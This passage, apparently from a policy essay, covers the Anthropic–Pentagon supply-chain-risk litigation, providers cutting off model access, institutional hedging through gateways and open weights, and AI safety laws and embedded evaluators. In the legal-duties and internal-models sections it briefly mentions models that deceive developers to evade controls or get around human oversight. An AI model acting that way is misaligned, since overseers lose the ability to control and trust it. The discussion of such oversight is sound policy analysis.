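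Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A commander may well want to know in advance that a contract dispute will not interfere with an operation. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin allowed, but it does not explain why a firm that makes uniforms should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

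### The appeals ruling

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, and challenges to it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed inclined to defer to the Pentagon. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government.

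The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile acts. The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it, with no need for a bad motive, so the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

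Anthropic replied that it had no switch to turn off the Pentagon's copy. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On free speech, the majority found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deliberate subversion by deception, not a supplier openly enforcing the terms of its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

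The majority was right about dependence, because a customer that holds a working copy of a model still needs someone to supply the next version, and a year-old model may be far behind. But every AI developer trains new versions, so by this reasoning every one of them is a potential risk. The main difference between suppliers is then whether they accept the government's terms, as Henderson feared.

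The ruling also makes hosting less useful as a safeguard against governments. Safety advocates want providers to keep control of their models partly so that providers can refuse harmful uses. A provider that sells to the US military now has a strong reason to give up that control. Three months before the ruling, the Commerce Department had relied on the same company's ability to withdraw a model.

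### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government. The designation under the 2018 law is still in effect, although the California court has set aside the other one.

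Court review came too late to prevent the main effects. The Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, and that deadline fell at the start of September, less than a week after Lin's ruling. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

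### What users lose when access ends

Federal employees lost Claude even faster than Anthropic's foreign customers would lose Fable 5 in June. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause funded work that used Anthropic's models. At the Department of Health and Human Services, staff were told the following Monday to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, which suggests nobody had done so earlier.

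A provider can also cut customers off for commercial reasons. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf had to find capacity elsewhere and steer its users towards other models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it removed older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many users objected, especially to losing GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI restored that model for paying customers. Customers with enough influence can sometimes get a withdrawal reversed, but the customers in these cases had no right to prevent it.

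Dependence on a provider does more harm when a customer can't switch quickly. Replacing a model in a simple chat tool may take an hour, but a company that has tested an agent's instructions and security approvals with one model may have to test all of them again with another. Even a reliable replacement would not help much if it lacked the ability the customer was paying for, as with defenders who needed Mythos 5 to look for software flaws.

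### Hedging by universities and governments

*Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes how Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences that depends on outside providers, prepared for this before the June shutdown. In a six-month trial, 300 staff and students used many companies' models through a single gateway, which checked each person's university login, limited spending and sent requests to servers in the EU by default. As at Athena, a small central staff managed identity and quotas for a campus, but Fontys did not own the most capable models it distributed.

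Fontys had considered running open-weight models on its own hardware. Huijts and Suilen rated that option and the gateway highest for control over data, but they rated running its own models low for feasibility because the chips and staff would have taken resources from teaching. They also wanted students to use the leading models they would encounter at work. With the gateway, the university can replace one provider with another by changing a setting.

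The gateway would have given Fontys only partial protection in June. Staff could have moved from Claude to another model within minutes, but hosting a model in Europe does not protect it from an American order to an American company. The university used OpenAI's GPT-4o from a Microsoft data centre in Sweden, and the June directive applied to "any destination worldwide". The safer alternatives were the open-weight models that a European company ran for the university in France.

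Governments can spend more on independence, and some had begun to before the shutdown. In 2024 Canada committed C$2 billion to domestic computing for AI. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. That September, Swiss universities published Apertus, an open-weight model with up to 70 billion weights. It was much smaller than the leading models, but no foreign company or government could withdraw it.

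Such spending reduces one kind of dependence but can increase dependence on Nvidia's chips, which most of the new data centres will need and which the US government also controls. The June order is a stronger argument for holding the weights than for building data centres alone, since a European data centre would still have lost access to Fable 5.

Grogan argues that any government, including the American one, is better off with open weights because no supplier can take them away. He wrote in March that open models had matched the best hosted ones, but they were months behind in later measurements. The appeals court's point about new versions also applies to open weights. A government that holds today's weights can use them forever, but unless it can train their successors, it depends on another developer to publish them. The strongest open-weight models now come from China, which few Western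 defence ministries would accept as a supplier.

### Legal duties and their limits

The law might control providers if their customers cannot. Existing rules mainly require large developers to disclose what they are doing about serious risks. The table also includes the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let in.

| Check | Starts | Main requirement | Does it reach a model used only internally? |
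|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Probably, since its text largely follows California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Depends on the scope of the audit |
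| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Documentation, and risk assessment and security for the most powerful models | Only in some cases |
| METR's staff at Anthropic | October 2026 | None in law | Yes, if their access matches that of employees |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | November 2026 | None in law | Depends on the agreed scope |

California's law defines an incident narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified. Even a timely report would have gone to California's emergency office, not to the Australian government.

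The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, about a millionth of investors' valuation of Anthropic this year. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety framework might hurt the company more than the fine. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so like any fixed computing threshold, it excludes models trained with fewer, however capable they are.

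An Illinois law signed in July is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Until those audits start in 2028, the state laws mostly depend on companies' own descriptions of their work.

The EU places more duties directly on the provider. Wang notes that providers must document their models and give information to the businesses that build on them, while organisations that use high-risk systems must supervise them and keep logs. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duty to prevent theft is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring good security for hosted weights.

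None of these rules gives customers a right to continued access or a vote on what a provider forbids. They also don't restrain a government that wants to command the provider. In the Pentagon dispute and the June shutdown, only the courts could have restrained the government, and they either ruled months later or never ruled.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from the nonprofit METR had access to the company much like its own employees have. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each studies an agreed subject and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

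Access like this can uncover problems that would never appear in a published framework. But a bank examiner has a regulator's authority to demand documents and order changes. METR's staff can report that a model is unsafe, but they cannot stop Anthropic from using it, and the company could presumably end the arrangement. Six people also cannot watch everything Anthropic's models do.

### Models that never go on sale

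If a company keeps its strongest models internal, as some employees have proposed, California's law still partly applies. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the market. One of its recitals, which guide how the Act is interpreted, excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that sold an internal model's work to European customers would probably remain covered, but one that used the model only to develop its next model might not be, at least until it sold the new model.
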